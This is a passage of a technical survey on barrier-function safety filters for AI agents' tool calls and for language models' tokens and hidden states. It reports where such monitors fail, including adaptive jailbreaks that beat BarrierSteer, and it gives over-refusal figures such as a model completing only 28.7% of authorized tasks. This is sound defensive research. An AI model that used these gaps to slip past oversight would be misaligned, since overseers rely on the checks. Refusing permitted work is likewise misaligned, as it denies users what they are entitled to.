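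Turchetta and colleagues also tested SafeMDP on a simulated Mars rover, in an area of 120 by 70 metres with a hill it couldn't climb and a crater it couldn't leave. In 525 iterations, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without an unsafe move. A version that didn't check for a return route soon reached a state with no safe path onwards. A version that checked for a return route but not for steepness went over the rim of the crater and attempted an unsafe move. A third version always measured the most uncertain safe state, whether or not that could enlarge the set of states known to be safe. It stayed safe but explored little of the area.

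The test used looser settings than the theorem requires, because the full guarantee makes the rover very cautious. The researchers fixed the width of the confidence intervals and aimed for safety in each iteration separately. The result is evidence that the approach works on this terrain, but it does not demonstrate the proven bound.

Exploring the whole safe area is wasteful if the robot only needs to reach one place. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) turned the method into an add-on named GoOSE, which works much like a safety filter. Another algorithm proposes a decision without regard to safety, and GoOSE allows the decision if it can already certify it as safe. Otherwise, GoOSE takes measurements at safe points relevant to the proposal until it either certifies the decision or establishes that safe measurements can't show whether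 it is safe. In the second case, the other algorithm has to propose a different decision. Across 64 route-finding problems on Martian maps, GoOSE needed 30% as many measurements as SafeMDP to find a first safe path.

### Learning from analogous cases

In both of these algorithms, the designers supply the transitions. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2021) covers the harder case in which the robot doesn't know where its actions lead and the outcomes are partly random. Its example is a tightrope walker who practises on a rope a few feet off the ground before crossing between two towers. A step on the low rope is analogous to the same step on the high one.

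The designers have to state such analogies in advance. For two state-action pairs, they specify which outcome of one corresponds to which outcome of the other, and set an upper limit on the total difference between the probabilities. They also set a minimum probability for every outcome that can happen.

The walker can use these two numbers to rule out an accident that nobody has observed. Suppose the minimum probability is 8%, the total difference is at most 2%, and the walker has established that a certain step on the low rope never leads to a fall. If the same step could lead to a fall on the high rope, the other outcomes would become less likely by the same amount. The total difference includes both changes, so the chance of a fall could be at most 1%. But every possible outcome has a probability of at least 8%, so a fall is impossible.

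The minimum also determines how much practice is enough. An outcome with a probability of 8% has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of never occurring in 100 attempts. For an outcome with a probability of 1 in 10,000, that chance is 99%, and the method does not protect against it if the designers set the minimum too high.

The algorithm, Analogous Safe-state Exploration, begins with a safe set in which the robot can move freely between all states. It plans a path to the goal, assuming that uncertain transitions will turn out favourably. If the whole path lies in the safe set, the robot follows it. If not, the robot practises actions inside the set that are analogous to those it needs at the edge, including the ones for getting back. The algorithm adds an action at the edge to the safe set once it has established a safe return from every possible outcome. When the whole path to the goal is safe, a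 separate policy brings the robot back to it from wherever it was practising.

Roderick and colleagues prove that, with a chosen probability, the robot never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs, and that it behaves noticeably worse than the best safe policy for only a limited number of steps. Their safety guarantee covers the whole run because small risks accumulate. A 0.1% risk per step becomes a 63% risk over a thousand steps. Trakas and colleagues' certificates limit the risk only at each step, so the user has to account for how it accumulates.

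In experiments on a grid of islands and a simple platform game, the algorithm reached no unsafe states. Three ordinary exploration algorithms, which also had the analogies but no safety rule, averaged between 85 and 5,016 unsafe states in the grid and between 83 and 768 in the game. The researchers had built these worlds and knew which actions were analogous, such as the same jump from two places on the same kind of surface. The experiments therefore show how the algorithm can perform with correct analogies, but they don't measure how often a designer would get the analogies right.

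### What has to be in place before the first step

Before exploring, each of these methods needs a safe starting point, a way to return to safety, and a rule that relates observed cases to unobserved ones.

| Method | Safe start | Way back | Rule for unobserved cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier with a learned allowance (Cheng and colleagues) | A state inside a valid safe set | An action that preserves enough margin despite the likely error | Similar states have similar errors |
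| Return with a required probability (Moldovan and Abbeel) | The home state | A single return policy that works in enough of the possible worlds | Beliefs that link what the robot sees to where it can move |
| Growing safe set (Turchetta and colleagues) | A connected seed set | A path through states classified as safe | Safety changes by at most L per unit of distance |
| Analogies (Roderick and colleagues) | A safe set the robot can move around in | A return path made of actions with analogues in the safe set | Analogies and limits on their error |

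The safe start can be very small. For SafeMDP, a single state is enough if it has an action that leads back to itself. But the agent does need a safe start, because without one, as Turchetta and colleagues note in the GoOSE paper, its very first decision may be unsafe.

The robot has to know a way back before it sets out, which rules out some actions that would have turned out well. In the Lipschitz example, the state two units away might be safe, and a robot that went there would often come to no harm. These methods still rule out the move because the robot can't distinguish a safe state from the crater in advance.

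The rule for unobserved cases is the hardest to check, because a wrong rule can agree with every observation the robot makes inside its safe set. If the ground is level right up to the edge of a cliff, the robot can't predict the drop from the ground it has covered, and more data from that ground would only make it more confident in the wrong rule. The rule has to come from outside the exploration, either from physics, as with brakes and slopes, or from a designer who understands the system.

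An agent that wants to try sync_folders could start safely with dummy files in scratch folders and back up the archive so that it can restore it if needed. It would still need a reason to believe that the tool will treat the archive the same way it treated the dummy files.

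## Writing tool calls as a control system, and where the assumptions fail

To build a safety filter for sync_folders, a control engineer would first have to define the state, the actions, the dynamics and the barrier function h. All four have counterparts in tool calls, and for some kinds of harm the method then works as it does for a vehicle.

### State, action, dynamics and h

The state consists of the agent's own record and the outside world, which Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) separate in *Revisable by Design*. The record contains the instructions, the results of earlier calls and the agent's conclusions. Software can always roll it back by cutting the text off at an earlier point, but some changes to the world are permanent. Rolling back only the record can cause harm, because an agent with no record of sending an email may send it again.

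The action is the tool call, and the dynamics are its effect on the world. Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBoundary*, describe a tool-using agent in these terms, as a controlled process that the agent observes only in part. Without the randomness that they allow for, their description comes to two rules:

next state = F(state, call)

returned text = O(next state, call)

The agent receives the returned text and never sees the next state itself. With F in place of the vehicle's motion, the discrete barrier condition is

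h(F(state, call)) ≥ (1 − γ) h(state)

To check this before the call runs, a filter needs enough information about the state to calculate h, and enough about F to predict how the call will change the state.

| Part | Vehicle near a wall | Call to sync_folders |
|---|---|---|
| State | Position and speed | Contents of both folders, backups, permissions, the tool's settings, the agent's record |
| Action | Acceleration | The tool's name and two folder names |
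| Dynamics | The laws of motion and the strength of the brakes | What the tool's code does to the folders |
| h | Distance left after braking | Some measure of how far the archive is from a permanent loss |

*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys control systems in which a language model acts as a slow supervisor. Every few seconds or minutes, the model chooses a target or a limit, which a conventional controller with proven stability follows at intervals of milliseconds. If the controller responds smoothly to its targets, a small error by the language model causes only a small error in the machine's input. A call to sync_folders has no such controller beneath it, so once the server starts deleting files, nothing monitors the archive and corrects the error.

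Researchers have also applied barrier functions to a language model's text and hidden states, which is a different task from predicting what a tool will do.

### A spending limit

The method works well for money. Suppose an agent may spend 100 euros in total on trying out paid tools. Let h be the amount left and choose γ = 0.2. A call that costs c lowers h by c, so the condition is

h − c ≥ 0.8h, or c ≤ 0.2h

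Each trial may cost at most a fifth of what is left. If every trial costs as much as the filter permits, the amounts are:

| Trial | Left before the trial | Highest permitted cost | Total spent afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 80 | 16 | 36 |
| 3 | 64 | 12.80 | 48.80 |
| 4 | 51.20 | 10.24 | 59.04 |
| 10 | 13.42 | 2.68 | 89.26 |

The total never passes 100, however many trials the agent makes. A trial that uses less leaves more for the next one. For example, if the first trial uses 5, the second may use up to 19.

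With γ = 1 the total would also stay within 100, but the first trial could spend all of it. The smaller value saves money for later trials but rules out some calls that the budget would cover. After seven trials at the highest allowed cost, about 21 euros remain, but no call may cost more than 4.19, so the agent can't try a tool with a fixed price of 5.

All of this works only if something caps each call's cost before the call runs. If the agent expects an unfamiliar tool to charge 20 euros and it charges 150, the first trial breaks the limit. A prepaid card with 20 euros on it caps the cost without requiring any information about the tool. The filter must also subtract the cap from the remaining budget as soon as it allows the call. Otherwise, an agent that sends six calls at once could get permission to spend 20 euros on each, or 120 in total.

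A budget can limit deletions in the same way if the tool accepts a cap. rsync, a widely used program for copying files, has an option that limits how many files it may delete. So does rclone, which copies files to and from cloud storage, although it sets no limit by default. The sync_folders tool has no such option. With a tool that does, and a budget of 100 deletions, the first trial could delete 20 files and the second 16. That is reasonable for temporary files, but in an archive one of the 20 could be the only copy of a contract.

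### A state that the filter can't see

The first difficulty with sync_folders is observing the state. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveys methods that give hard safety guarantees during learning, and its framework assumes that the whole state can be observed to within a known error. A vehicle needs two sensors for this, one for position and one for speed. The agent can list the contents of both folders, but it may be unable to find out whether copies of the files exist elsewhere, whether the server keeps deleted files for thirty days, or how the operator has configured the tool.

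After the call, the returned text may not settle what happened. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, describe four ways in which a tool's response and its effect can come apart:

- The connection times out after the server has received the request.
- The change takes effect, but a check made straight afterwards still returns the old data.
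- The server completes only part of the action and may still report success.
- Another program has changed the data since the agent last looked, so the call fails.

The proposed remedy is a wrapper that checks whether a call already had its intended result before repeating it. In 300 simulated runs, it reduced duplicate actions while task success stayed about the same. But a person has to write the check for each tool, and nobody has done that for an unfamiliar one. Software can't infer the intended result from the call alone, for example that an invoice should exist and have the right amount.

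Reading information before acting is usually harmless, but some reads have lasting effects. For example, a one-time link stops working once someone opens it. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) tests agents on "trap reads", in which reading something prevents a change the agent needs to make later.

However, a filter doesn't need every detail of the world. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) replaces the full state with a short list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent can write files, whether it is in a protected directory, and whether an irreversible call has already run. The agent's possible actions are types of call, plus HALT, which hands control to a person.

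The list of facts has to contain everything that affects what happens next. In a simulated file system, a statistical test on the logs found no sign that Baheri and Wei had left anything out. When they removed the fact recording whether the user had confirmed the change, the test detected a problem in four of the seven combinations of state and action that had enough data to test. The test can show that a list is incomplete but can't prove that it is complete, and it covers only actions that appear in the logs.

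### Small changes in text

Engineers often fill gaps in their knowledge of a machine by assuming that similar actions have similar effects. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues, for instance, state the discrete barrier condition for dynamics that are locally Lipschitz, so that a small change in the state or action has a limited effect on the next state. The proof that the system stays in the safe set needs only the barrier inequality to hold at each step, so it applies to tool calls too. The Lipschitz assumption becomes important when a filter has to predict the effect of a new call from calls it has already seen.

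One character can greatly change what a tool call does. If a user tells rsync to copy /src/foo to /dest, it creates a folder named foo inside /dest. With a slash at the end of the source, /src/foo/, it puts the contents of foo into /dest instead. The --delete option removes files from the destination that are missing from the source, so the slash determines whether rsync can delete files only in /dest/foo or anywhere in /dest.

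The Lipschitz rule from safe exploration can express this, but the result is useless. Let a harmless call have safety 1 and a destructive call −1, and measure the distance between calls in characters. Since one character can change the value from 1 to −1, L must be at least 2. For a call one character away from a known harmless one, the rule then guarantees a safety of only

1 − 2 × 1 = −1

So the rule certifies only the call the agent has already made, and even repeating that exact call may be destructive if the folders have changed.

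A distance based on meaning would be better than one based on characters. But the designer must already understand the tool to know that the slash matters while the order of two options may not.

### No nearest safe call

A barrier filter usually replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Krasowski and colleagues point out that a suitable distance between actions may not exist when the actions are discrete. Swapping the arguments in sync_folders("reports", "archive") could delete new reports that aren't in the archive yet. Changing "archive" to "archive2" adds only one character and may well be harmless, but the call then doesn't update the archive.

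Instead of finding the nearest permitted action, the filter can substitute another action from a verified set or offer the agent only permitted actions from the start. In Krasowski and colleagues' experiments with a simulated pendulum and quadrotor, substitution worked best on average, even though the new action need not resemble the original.

With a language model, a filter can also refuse the call and ask for another. In one experiment by Baheri and Wei, the filter did this up to three times in a row and halted the agent at the fourth refusal. One small language model succeeded in 3.3% of episodes without the filter and 38.7% with it, because the refusals made it go back for a confirmation it had skipped. *LEANGUARD* (2026) presents a system that checks each call against formal policies. If the system refuses a call, the language model can use the feedback to correct it, or the system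 can repair the call itself and prove that the new version complies. This is a good solution when the rules cover the tool, but if the tool is unfamiliar, a proof that a call complies with the policy doesn't establish what the tool will do.

Tool calls meet one of the method's requirements more easily than aircraft do, because an agent can usually stop. Baheri and Wei assume that it always can, but there are exceptions, such as an agent that has deleted some original files before it finished copying them. Still, if the filter refuses the first trial call, nothing changes.

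### Other people and programs

Suppose the agent lists both folders at 10:00 and finds that every file in the archive is also in the reports folder. The filter could then allow the call without knowing whether the tool copies or mirrors, since a mirroring tool would have nothing to delete. At 10:01 a colleague saves the only copy of a contract in the archive. At 10:02 the agent calls the tool, which turns out to be a mirroring tool and deletes the contract.

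A reading can go out of date before the agent acts on it, which security researchers call a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) examined 66 realistic tasks in banking, travel, chat and office software, and found that 56 relied on an earlier reading still being true when the agent acted. Combining the check and the action into a single tool shortened the average gap between them in the chat environment from 1.7 seconds to 0.07 seconds.

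*Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (Shu, 2026) ties each permission to the exact call and the facts that justified it. In one experiment, the mechanism stopped all 4,403 calls whose context had become invalid and let through all 5,899 whose context was still valid. On a broader external test, however, 25% of 2,560 attacks produced an invalid effect. Such a mechanism can check only the facts its designers chose to track.

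Control engineering treats other actors as disturbances, which a filter can allow for if their maximum size is known. The adaptive cruise control in Liu et al. used a range for the speed of the car ahead. There is no such range for what a colleague may save in a folder, or what a server's owner may change in a tool overnight.

### A barrier with only two values

The money left in a budget shrinks by degrees, but a file either exists or doesn't. Let h = 1 while every file in the archive is intact, and h = −1 once any of them is permanently lost. While the files are intact, the barrier condition is

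h(next state) ≥ 1 − γ

Since γ is greater than 0 and at most 1, the right-hand side is at least 0 and less than 1. The left-hand side can only be 1 or −1, so the condition holds exactly when the left-hand side is 1, whatever the value of γ. The condition therefore reduces to a ban on any call that deletes a file.

The ban may be a sensible rule, but it lacks the two properties that made the barrier useful: gradual slowing near the boundary and a pull back towards the safe set. The filter slows the vehicle more and more as its margin from the wall shrinks, but here the margin stays at 1 until a call destroys the files. After that loss, the condition becomes h(next state) ≥ −(1 − γ). A value of −1 never satisfies this, so the next call would have to restore the files, which is impossible if the loss is irreversible.

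The filter still has to account for a call's later effects. Suppose a call schedules a mirroring job that will delete files at midnight, and nobody can cancel it. The files remain intact until then, but their loss is already certain, like the crash of the car two feet from the wall. To be a valid barrier, h has to change to −1 when the agent schedules the job.

A better h might restore the gradual warning, for example by counting how many steps away the harm is. In Baheri and Wei's simulated file system, an agent can cause harm by changing permissions in the production directory without confirmation and then writing or deleting there. A filter can intervene at the permission change. Baheri and Wei also calculate an upper bound on the probability of harm over the remaining steps. The amount by which this bound falls below an acceptable risk could serve as a margin.

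Both measures depend on the dynamics, because a filter can't compute the number of steps to harm without a model of where each call leads. One call to sync_folders might destroy the archive, or the tool might be incapable of destroying it. A finer scale for h wouldn't resolve that uncertainty. In the spending example, the cap on each call stopped the first trial from using the whole budget. A cap on deletions would likewise have to come from outside sync_folders.

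### The first call

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) says that shields assume known safety dynamics, and that the environments of language-model agents "structurally violate" this assumption. This is accurate for a tool whose effects nobody has observed, but too sweeping for a fixed set of well-understood tools, since an engineer can write down what each one does.

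Baheri and Wei's method requires less. It estimates the probabilities of outcomes from logs, but needs a list of the possible outcomes. If the list for sync_folders includes deletion and no log covers the tool, the filter treats deletion as possible and blocks any call where this would exceed the permitted risk. If the list wrongly omits deletion, the filter may allow the call, but the guarantee no longer holds.

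Any other filter faces the same choice. Two servers could both offer a tool called sync_folders, where one copies files and the other mirrors them and would delete part of the archive. Before the call, everything the agent and the filter can observe is the same on both servers, including the tool's name, its description and the contents of the folders. Real tools differ in this way, since rsync leaves extra files in the destination unless the user asks to delete them, whereas rclone's sync command deletes them by default.

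1. The filter bases its decision on what it can observe, so it allows the first call with the same probability p on both servers.
2. On the mirroring server, the call destroys files if it runs, so the probability of harm is p.
3. A filter that is certain to prevent harm must have p = 0. It therefore blocks the harmless tool as well.
4. A blocked call reveals nothing about the tool. At the next proposal the filter has no new information about which tool it is dealing with, so it must block again.

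Such a filter never finds out that the copying tool is harmless.

Allowing a small risk of harm helps very little. Suppose the filter must keep the total probability of harm, over all proposals, to at most δ. The two servers are indistinguishable until a call runs, so the probability that a call ever runs is the same on both. On the mirroring server, running the call causes harm, so this probability is at most δ. The agent therefore has at most a δ chance of discovering that the tool is safe on the copying server. If δ = 1%, the agent has at least a 99% chance of never getting to use a harmless tool.

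The argument doesn't depend on how the filter decides. A more capable language model in the filter would help only if it detected a difference between the servers that a weaker model missed.

The closest published result is a theorem in *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025). In it, an agent meets a series of situations and either acts or abstains in each. Acting can earn at most 1 but can lose any amount, while abstaining earns 0 and teaches the agent nothing. The proof compares two worlds that look the same until the agent acts. Acting always earns 1 in the first world, but in the second it causes a loss that grows with the unfamiliarity of the situation. If every situation is very unfamiliar, no algorithm can do well in both worlds, because an agent that acts risks a huge loss in the second and an agent that never acts misses a gain in every situation in the first.

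*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives a starker example called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and it has to guess because nothing indicates which is which. An agent considering a trial tool call can stay safe by not making the call, but then it doesn't learn what the tool does.

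### Whether any two tools really look alike

The argument assumes that an agent can't tell the two tools apart before the call. One could object that this is seldom true, because agents know a great deal about software in general. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) makes a similar point about exploration, noting that it takes very little prior knowledge to see that buying a book about tigers is safer than buying a tiger. Likewise, an agent doesn't have to run a tool called wipe_disk to learn that it is dangerous.

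An agent can also use more evidence to tell apart many cases that look alike at first. Yang and colleagues built pairs of tasks with the same tools and a similar workflow. In each pair, one task looked risky but was authorized, and the other looked routine but required an unauthorized action. GPT-5.5 avoided unsafe actions in 99.5% of the routine-looking tasks, but completed only 28.7% of the authorized ones. The researchers then added a module that used evidence from the task so far to revise the agent's reasoning before each action. Across ten systems, it raised completion of the authorized tasks by an average of 18.2 percentage points and safety on the unauthorized ones by 5.4 points. The earlier refusals were therefore partly a failure to use available evidence. The first-call argument concerns cases where the decisive evidence would appear only after the call.

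An agent might also get evidence about a new tool from its similarity to known ones. Liaw and Plaut assume that the value of acting changes at a limited rate as situations become less familiar. Their agent acts only within a trusted region around what it knows, and refrains even there if the evidence already shows that acting is harmful. The approach works if enough situations fall near familiar ones.

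Two tools' similar purpose is weak evidence that they have similar side effects. rsync and rclone do much the same job, but they handle deletion and a trailing slash on the source path differently. rclone always synchronises the contents of the source folder, with or without the slash. An agent used to rsync might leave out the slash, expecting a new subfolder, and then find that rclone had made the whole destination match the source. Training may not solve this. Kovalenko and Redchych found that small language models trained to ask for confirmation before destructive calls associated the habit with the tools' names, and lost much of it on tools they hadn't seen.

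Such knowledge usually gives a probability, which can be enough for a decision even though it can't rule out harm. Suppose the agent puts the chance that sync_folders mirrors at 5%, and losing the old reports would create 1,000 hours of work for the team. The expected loss from the call is 50 hours, so the agent should copy the files by hand if that takes two hours. If the team has a backup that takes an hour to restore, the expected loss falls to three minutes and the call is worth making. Without a backup, the agent would have to lower its estimate from 5% to 0.005% to reach the same expected loss, and a one-sentence description could hardly justify that. A malicious server could also write its description to resemble those of harmless tools.

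### What could break the tie

Plaut and colleagues group the known ways around "Heaven or Hell" by whether they assume that every error is recoverable, that the agent has prior knowledge, or that it can get outside help. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) also lists simulated exploration and exploration within bounds. For sync_folders, these approaches amount to giving the agent trusted information, limiting its permissions, or running a trial whose effects someone can contain or reverse.

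An agent can tell the two servers apart before the call if it has trusted information, such as the tool's source code, a reliable label that says whether the tool deletes data, or advice from a colleague who has used it. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent that can consult a mentor and apply the answers to similar situations can come close to the mentor's performance while asking less and less often. But consulting a mentor only helps here if the mentor knows more about the tool than the agent does.

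Some tools can preview their effects. rclone's documentation warns that sync can cause data loss and advises users to test it first with --dry-run, which makes no permanent changes. This is good advice for a well-known program. With an unfamiliar tool, the agent would have to trust that the preview changes nothing, because running the preview already means calling the tool for the first time.

Limited permissions work even if the agent learns nothing in advance. If the tool can add files to the archive but can't delete or overwrite them, the first call can't destroy the old reports on either server. A mirroring tool might also return a permission error that reveals what it tried to do. The restriction has to apply to the account the tool uses. If the server has its own administrator access to the archive, limits on the agent's account make no difference.

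The remaining option is to try the tool in a sandbox, on scratch folders, or with a backup that the tool can't reach. For a tool that sends messages, the operator would need a mock mail server or a limit on whom the tool can contact.

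## Barrier functions applied to a language model's text and hidden states

An agent may not know the dynamics of an unfamiliar tool, but the dynamics of the text that calls it are simple. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new state is the old text plus that token. Several research groups have built barrier filters for this process, mostly to keep chatbots from giving toxic or harmful answers. The same kind of filter could check a tool call as the model writes it.

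### Filtering the next token

Miyaoka and Inoue (2025), in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, treat the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. Their h uses a classifier that scores a text as positive, neutral or negative in tone. It equals the positive score minus the larger of the other two. The filter then applies the discrete barrier condition:

h(text with the new token) ≥ (1 − γ) h(text so far)

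Suppose the text so far scores 0.8 and γ = 0.5. A token that lowers the score to 0.5 passes, but one that lowers it to 0.3 fails, even though the text would still count as positive. The filter checks tokens from most to least probable until 30 have passed, and the model then samples one of those in proportion to their original probabilities.

In the main experiment, Llama 3 8B continued the first five tokens of each of 50 Reddit posts, chosen because the unfiltered model's continuations were not positive. Another language model rated the results. Average positivity was 0.24 without the filter and between 0.35 and 0.39 with it, for γ from 0.2 to 1, though the text became slightly less natural. At γ = 0, where the score may never fall, positivity rose to 0.66, but the filter rejected about 10,500 candidate tokens per text. One continuation ended in a string of hashtags such as "#lovely #fun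 #easter".

Checking every token can be too strict because a sentence may start badly and end well, so a second version of the filter checks three tokens at a time. Miyaoka and Inoue compared it with a method that generates several candidates and keeps the best one, even if none is good. That method produced non-positive text in 30% of cases with two candidates and in none with five. The filter produced none in either comparison. It accepts only text that passes its classifier, but there is no proof that such text always exists. The classifier may also misclassify fragments because it was trained on whole texts.

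With a classifier for dangerous commands, such a filter could stop a call to wipe_disk before the model finished writing it. For sync_folders("reports", "archive"), it would have to wait for the second argument, which names the folder at risk. Even the complete call has the same text whether the tool copies files or mirrors them, so h has the same value in both cases.

### Steering hidden states

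For each token it processes, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, at each of its layers. A hidden state reflects the whole text up to that token and may show, for example, that the model is about to comply with a harmful request. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) introduces BarrierSteer, a method that applies barrier functions to hidden states. The state is the hidden state at layer 20, the action is a change to it, and h is a small neural network trained to tell the hidden states of safe answers from those of unsafe ones. The training labels apply to whole answers, so every token of a harmful answer counts as an unsafe example, even innocuous opening words.

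BarrierSteer treats the change from one token's hidden state to the next as a velocity that it can set freely. When h is negative, it calculates the closest velocity that satisfies the barrier condition, and the model continues from the adjusted hidden state. This takes 2.4 milliseconds per adjusted token, compared with at least 140 for SaP, an earlier method that searches for the adjustment step by step.

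BarrierSteer intervenes only when h is already negative, where the barrier condition pushes the system back towards the safe set. A larger α therefore makes the correction stronger. In the wall example, a larger α let the vehicle approach faster because h was still positive.

The researchers tested BarrierSteer on four open models with HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests and methods for disguising them. They trained the barriers on 320 harmful behaviours and tested them on 80 others. The "standard" columns below show average results across nine attack methods that also supplied training data. The adaptive attack, which the researchers used only for testing, searches for prompts that work against the defended model.

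| Model | Standard attacks, no defence | Standard, SaP | Standard, BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack, no defence | Adaptive, BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 70% | 53.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 23.9% | 0.8% | 74% | 19.6% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% | 6.9% | 1.3% | 72% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 5.4% | 0.7% | 62% | 24.8% |

The figures are the share of attacks that succeeded. BarrierSteer stopped almost all of the standard attacks, but the adaptive attack still succeeded about half the time on Gemma. Scores on a general knowledge test changed by less than two points. The claim that the method preserves ability is weaker for mathematics, where Qwen's score on school-level problems fell from 24.9% to 13.0%. SaP caused a similar drop on that model.

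Stronger steering stops more attacks but makes the model considerably less useful. On Qwen, raising α from 0.01 to 1 cut the adaptive attack's success rate from 24.8% to 2.7%. It also raised refusals of harmless requests from 29% to 77% and lowered the knowledge score from 55.7% to 37.8%.

BarrierSteer can also combine barriers for different kinds of harm, using a smooth function that never exceeds their smallest margin. In another test on Qwen, the researchers trained 14 barriers separately, each on one category of harm. The rate of harmful answers was 22.8% without steering, 4.7% on average with a single barrier, and 0.9% with all 14 combined.

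Tran and colleagues say the method has no worst-case guarantee, for two reasons. The training data are finite and the number of possible texts and hidden states is enormous, so a learned barrier can't certify all of them. Even if the classifier labels a hidden state safe, the model's later layers and its choice of tokens can still produce unsafe text. They add that a single correction may not bring the hidden state back into the safe set.

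For a trial call, a barrier on hidden states might detect a danger that a text classifier misses. A model trained on text about file synchronisation may associate it with deletion, and its hidden state could reflect this before it calls sync_folders. But if a copying tool and a mirroring tool had identical descriptions, they would produce identical hidden states, and the barrier could not distinguish them.

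### Controlling only the first token

BarrierSteer has to learn its barrier function h from examples, with no proof that h is valid. *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* (Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada, 2025) proves that almost any smooth function is a valid barrier in an idealised language model.

The transformer, the kind of neural network used in most language models, processes text in layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets one token's hidden state influence those of other tokens. Silvestre and colleagues treat the passage through a transformer's layers as continuous time. The state consists of the hidden states of all tokens, and the action is a change to the first token's hidden state. The function h is a toxicity limit minus a classifier's score for the last token, the token the model uses to predict the next word.

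The action affects h with a delay, because it moves the first token, which then affects the last token's movement through attention. A car's brakes similarly change its speed first and its position later. The proof therefore uses a second-order barrier condition, which also takes into account how fast h is changing. The main result is that h satisfies this condition for almost every choice of the attention parameters, provided the classifier is smooth and its slope is not zero on the edge of the safe set or in the region considered outside it. The controller may push the first token as hard as necessary. The paper doesn't design or test such a controller.

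The theorem is useful because it shows how much one token can influence the output. However, h would qualify as a barrier function equally well whether the classifier measured toxicity or politeness. The barrier condition ruled out 10 − x for a vehicle with limited brakes, but it excludes almost nothing when the controller has unlimited control over the first token. Meeting the condition shows that a controller can keep the score within the limit, but whether that prevents harm depends on the classifier.

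Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation via Barrier* that the theorem's "almost every" applies to only one state at a time, and that the exceptional parameters may differ between states. For example, suppose control fails only when a parameter p equals the state y. Each y then has only one bad value of p, but a model with p = 0.4 still loses control whenever it reaches y = 0.4.

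A trained model has fixed parameters but passes through many states, so before relying on the guarantee, someone has to check the whole region where the model will operate. Everywhere in that region, changes to the first token must be able to move the last token in every direction, which means that a certain determinant is never zero. The classifier's slope must also be nonzero throughout the region.

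Singh and colleagues also replace the barrier with a barrier Lyapunov function, a penalty that grows without limit as h approaches a chosen minimum ε. One version is

V = log(h / (h − ε))

With ε = 0.1, the penalty is about 0.4 at h = 0.3 and 2.4 at h = 0.11. Whenever h is below a target, here 0.3, the filter requires the penalty to fall. In continuous time, this keeps h at or above the target, or above its starting value if that was lower. For this to hold, the system must stay in the checked region and start with h rising fast enough, or not falling too fast.

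The researchers simulated a very small transformer with two tokens, whose parameters they could check. Over 150 runs, the median closest approach to the toxicity limit was 0.34 with the new filter and 0.08 with an ordinary barrier filter. The new filter used about 56 times as much control effort. In two runs h still fell below 0.1, possibly because the simulation moved in steps while the proof assumes continuous control. When the researchers added a disturbance designed to cause failure, the system crossed the toxicity limit in 18% of runs with the new filter and 55% with the ordinary one. With twice the disturbance, it crossed the limit in 65% and 78% of runs, respectively. The researchers make no claims about deployed language models.

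A larger margin protects against small errors in the score, but the score for a call to an unfamiliar tool may be badly wrong.

### A monitor trained on consequences

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) defines safety by what happens in the world after the agent acts. The state is the true state of the world, which the agent knows only through text, and the action is whatever the agent writes, such as a command or advice to a person. The paper replaces h with a safety value, the smallest margin that would occur if the agent did everything it could from now on to avoid failure. Section 2 obtained h from backup manoeuvres in a similar way, but here the system has to learn the best manoeuvre.

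One of their tests shows why the whole sequence matters. An agent has a shopping cart with seven items costing $469.89 in total and a budget of $50. It can remove five items before checkout. In one run, Llama-3.1-8B removed items in this order:

| Item removed | Total left in the cart | Lowest total still possible at checkout |
|---|---|---|
| $68.50 | $401.39 | $31.46 |
| $23.95 | $377.44 | $31.46 |
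| $14.47 | $362.97 | $50.99 |
| $34.00 | $328.97 | $118.98 |
| $209.99 | $118.98 | $118.98 |

Each removal brought the total closer to the budget, so a check of only its immediate effect would have approved all five. But the third removal made failure unavoidable, because four items remained, the agent could remove only two more, and the cheapest remaining pair cost $50.99. The safety value turned negative at this step, two removals before checkout.

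The researchers' system, ReGuard, learns to estimate this value by trial and error in a simulator. It is a version of the small model Llama-3.2-1B, trained as follows:

1. ReGuard writes an action, and the simulator carries it out.
2. The simulator returns the new margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle.
3. Training moves the value of the action towards the smaller of this margin and the best value available from the next state. A discount gives later outcomes less weight.

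Once trained, ReGuard works as a safety filter. Its monitor passes any proposed action with a positive value, and its fallback policy replaces the others. ReGuard can protect different agents without retraining or access to their parameters.

Pandya and colleagues list function calls among the actions their approach covers, but none of their three test settings involves general-purpose tools. The closest is the shop, where ReGuard kept seven of eight carts within budget. The untrained Llama models kept four or five within budget, and GPT-4o kept seven without special training. These differences are weak evidence because there were only eight carts.

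The driving test is more informative. A simulated car had to pass obstacles, and the guardrail received only a written description of the scene. With each system driving the car by itself, the results were:

| System | Reached the goal | Crashed or left the road |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with access to the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on another language model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
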